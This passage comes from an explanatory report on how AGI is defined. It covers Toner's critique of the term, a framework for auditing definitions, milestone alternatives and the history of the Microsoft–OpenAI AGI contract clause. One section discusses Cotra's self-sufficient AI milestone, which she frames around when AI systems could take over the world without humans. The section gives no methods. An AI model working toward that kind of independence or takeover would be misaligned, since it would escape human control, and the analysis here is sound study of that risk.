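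The commentary is right that critics raise their standards after machines meet them. Scientific American mentions the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's complaint that people redraw the boundary of real intelligence whenever a machine reaches it. Changing the standard is unfair if the only purpose is to exclude machines, but reasonable if people chose the original test because they expected a machine that passed it to have certain other abilities, and it didn't. For example, people would have good reason to look for a better test if a machine could chat convincingly but could not remember the chat a day later.

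### Whether the term has lost its use

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AGI is a vague concept, a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, but draws a different conclusion. She argues that the term worked when the best programs could only read postcodes or filter spam, because all of these ideas were far away in roughly the same direction. The best systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, and people who use the word may mean completely different things.

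Irving has made a similar comparison, with a drive to a region whose edges blur as one arrives. "The Alps", for example, is a good enough direction from 500 miles away, but two passengers in the foothills can disagree about whether they have arrived even though both can see exactly where they are. A more detailed map would settle the disagreement only if it marked a boundary.

Toner thinks the cause is the jaggedness of AI. If machines had progressed smoothly from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, they might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it ten or more years away. She thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when the first version of ChatGPT was clearly general but well below human level in most ways.

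Astra fits her account well, since it meets two of the definitions in the table and fails two. But the problem she describes comes from using "AGI" without a definition. Two people can still work out whether they agree if they use "Competent AGI" or "90% of the tasks on the 2019 list", although the definition of the first needs a figure for "most". Her argument is a good reason to stop using the bare word, but a weaker reason to abandon the more exact terms.

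Toner suggests "superintelligence" as a word for AI far beyond today's, because superintelligence is still distant enough for the word to indicate a direction. One of her readers replied that people are already diluting the term. Exact definitions of it also have problems. The AI Futures Project's definition, for example, depends on the choice of scale.

### Judging the definition before the claim

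Aguilera Briones proposes judging a definition before judging any claim that uses it. His framework scores how well a definition could serve as a public standard, using five criteria. It adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from it, who certifies a result, whether outsiders can verify that result, and who may revise the definition.

To be scored, a definition must be precise enough to identify what it measures. It must have a named author, laboratory or standards body. It must also have appeared in a peer-reviewed publication or formal technical report, or be the working position of an influential organisation. The statements by Brockman and Huang would fail the first condition, so someone applying the framework to Astra would have to ask them which definition they meant before looking at that definition's scores.

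If Brockman answered "the Charter's", that definition would do badly in the audit. OpenAI wrote it, can change it, and gains if people believe that Astra meets it. The Charter does not specify what outsiders should measure or who should certify the result, so an independent assessor would have to choose the measures and provide the certification.

Aguilera Briones applied the framework to a similar claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He used sources from 2024 and 2025.

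| Approach to defining AGI | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Could be certified |
| Levels of capability | Not certified |
| Human mental abilities | Not certified |
| Efficient learning of new skills | Not certified |
| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that machines replace labour |
| Refusal to define AGI by a threshold | No yes-or-no verdict |

He chose the definitions and scored them all himself, and he says other people need to apply the framework before it can be considered validated. If two assessors scored the same definition very differently, the framework would only have moved the disagreement to an earlier stage. The framework's audit is more immediately useful, because questions such as who profits and who may revise the wording have factual answers.

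### Milestones in place of AGI

The alternative is to name an event whose importance is obvious. Toner suggests several: fully automated AI research, which could make progress much faster; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses; and conscious AI, which would change how people ought to treat it. Naming one of these describes a person's worry better than "AGI" does, although consciousness is at least as hard to test for as AGI.

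Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed with a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, partly because it could not run a profitable vending machine, but she did not think the dispute was very interesting. She prefers a milestone that she has developed in more detail, a self-sufficient AI population, in which the AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

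To do that, they would have to operate robots that repaired power stations and replaced worn-out chips. For long-term growth they would probably need to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres and power plants. They would also have to find substitutes when materials ran short and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Astra does not meet this milestone, because people still do much of the work of running the mines, factories and power grids it depends on.

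The milestone concerns deployment as well as ability. An AI system that could run a power station would still not meet it if it had no robots there. Cotra considers this an advantage, since she expects companies to automate quickly once they can. Early in 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived may find that forecast absurd, which exposes a real disagreement that the shared term "AGI" had hidden.

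Even so, it is hard to say exactly when this milestone has been reached. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them. Nobody can run the full test, though an inspector could check parts of it, such as whether a chip factory operates for a year with no staff. The milestone also does not define general intelligence, since bacteria can keep copying themselves without people. Cotra chose it because she wants to know when AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

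A milestone loses most of its value if its author doesn't define it in advance. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. If they do, OpenAI will decide what counts as success after seeing what its system can do.

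### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

People can avoid the term "AGI" in conversation, but the parties to a contract that uses it need a way to decide whether AGI has been achieved. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle this. Under their original arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

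| Agreement | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Not stated in the report |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that an expert panel verifies | Exclusive access, shared revenue and rights to research methods |
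| April 2026 | No mention in the published summary | Nothing in the published summary |

The 2019 wording closely follows OpenAI's Charter. It became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording gave no figure for "most". In the earlier example of an economy with 60 cleaners and 40 office workers, Microsoft would have lost its rights if "most" referred to wages and kept them if it referred to workers. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a legal dispute as almost inevitable, given the vague terms and the money at stake.

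The $100 billion figure was much easier to check. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a version in which the figure was added to the Charter's definition, so a system had to outperform people at most valuable work and also generate the returns. If profit alone had been enough, a program that only placed advertisements could have qualified. With both conditions, a system as general as any person would still have failed if competition kept its price down. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the condition also protected Microsoft for years.

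Under the October 2025 terms described at the start of the report, a panel of independent experts would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the verdict, and would include models developed after AGI.

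Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement in February that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. If those terms had still applied in September, OpenAI could have made Brockman's opinion a formal declaration, and the panel would then have faced the gaps in the table above. Its members could have agreed on all of Astra's scores and still disagreed about whether Microsoft should keep receiving its share of revenue, because the published terms did not explain how to determine a majority of valuable work and no one had compared Astra with workers across the economy.

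The companies replaced the arrangement on April 27, 2026, more than four months before Astra's launch. Microsoft (2026) published a summary of the new terms, and OpenAI published the same one:

- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
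- Microsoft no longer pays a share of revenue to OpenAI.

The summary does not mention AGI or the expert panel. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and the wording leaves little doubt about this for the revenue payments. But the summary is not the contract, and it omits the rights to research methods, which had depended partly on the panel's verdict. The contract could still refer to AGI in its terms for those rights. The licence and the payments now depend on calendar dates and a sum of money, so neither company needs to know whether Astra is AGI to apply those terms.
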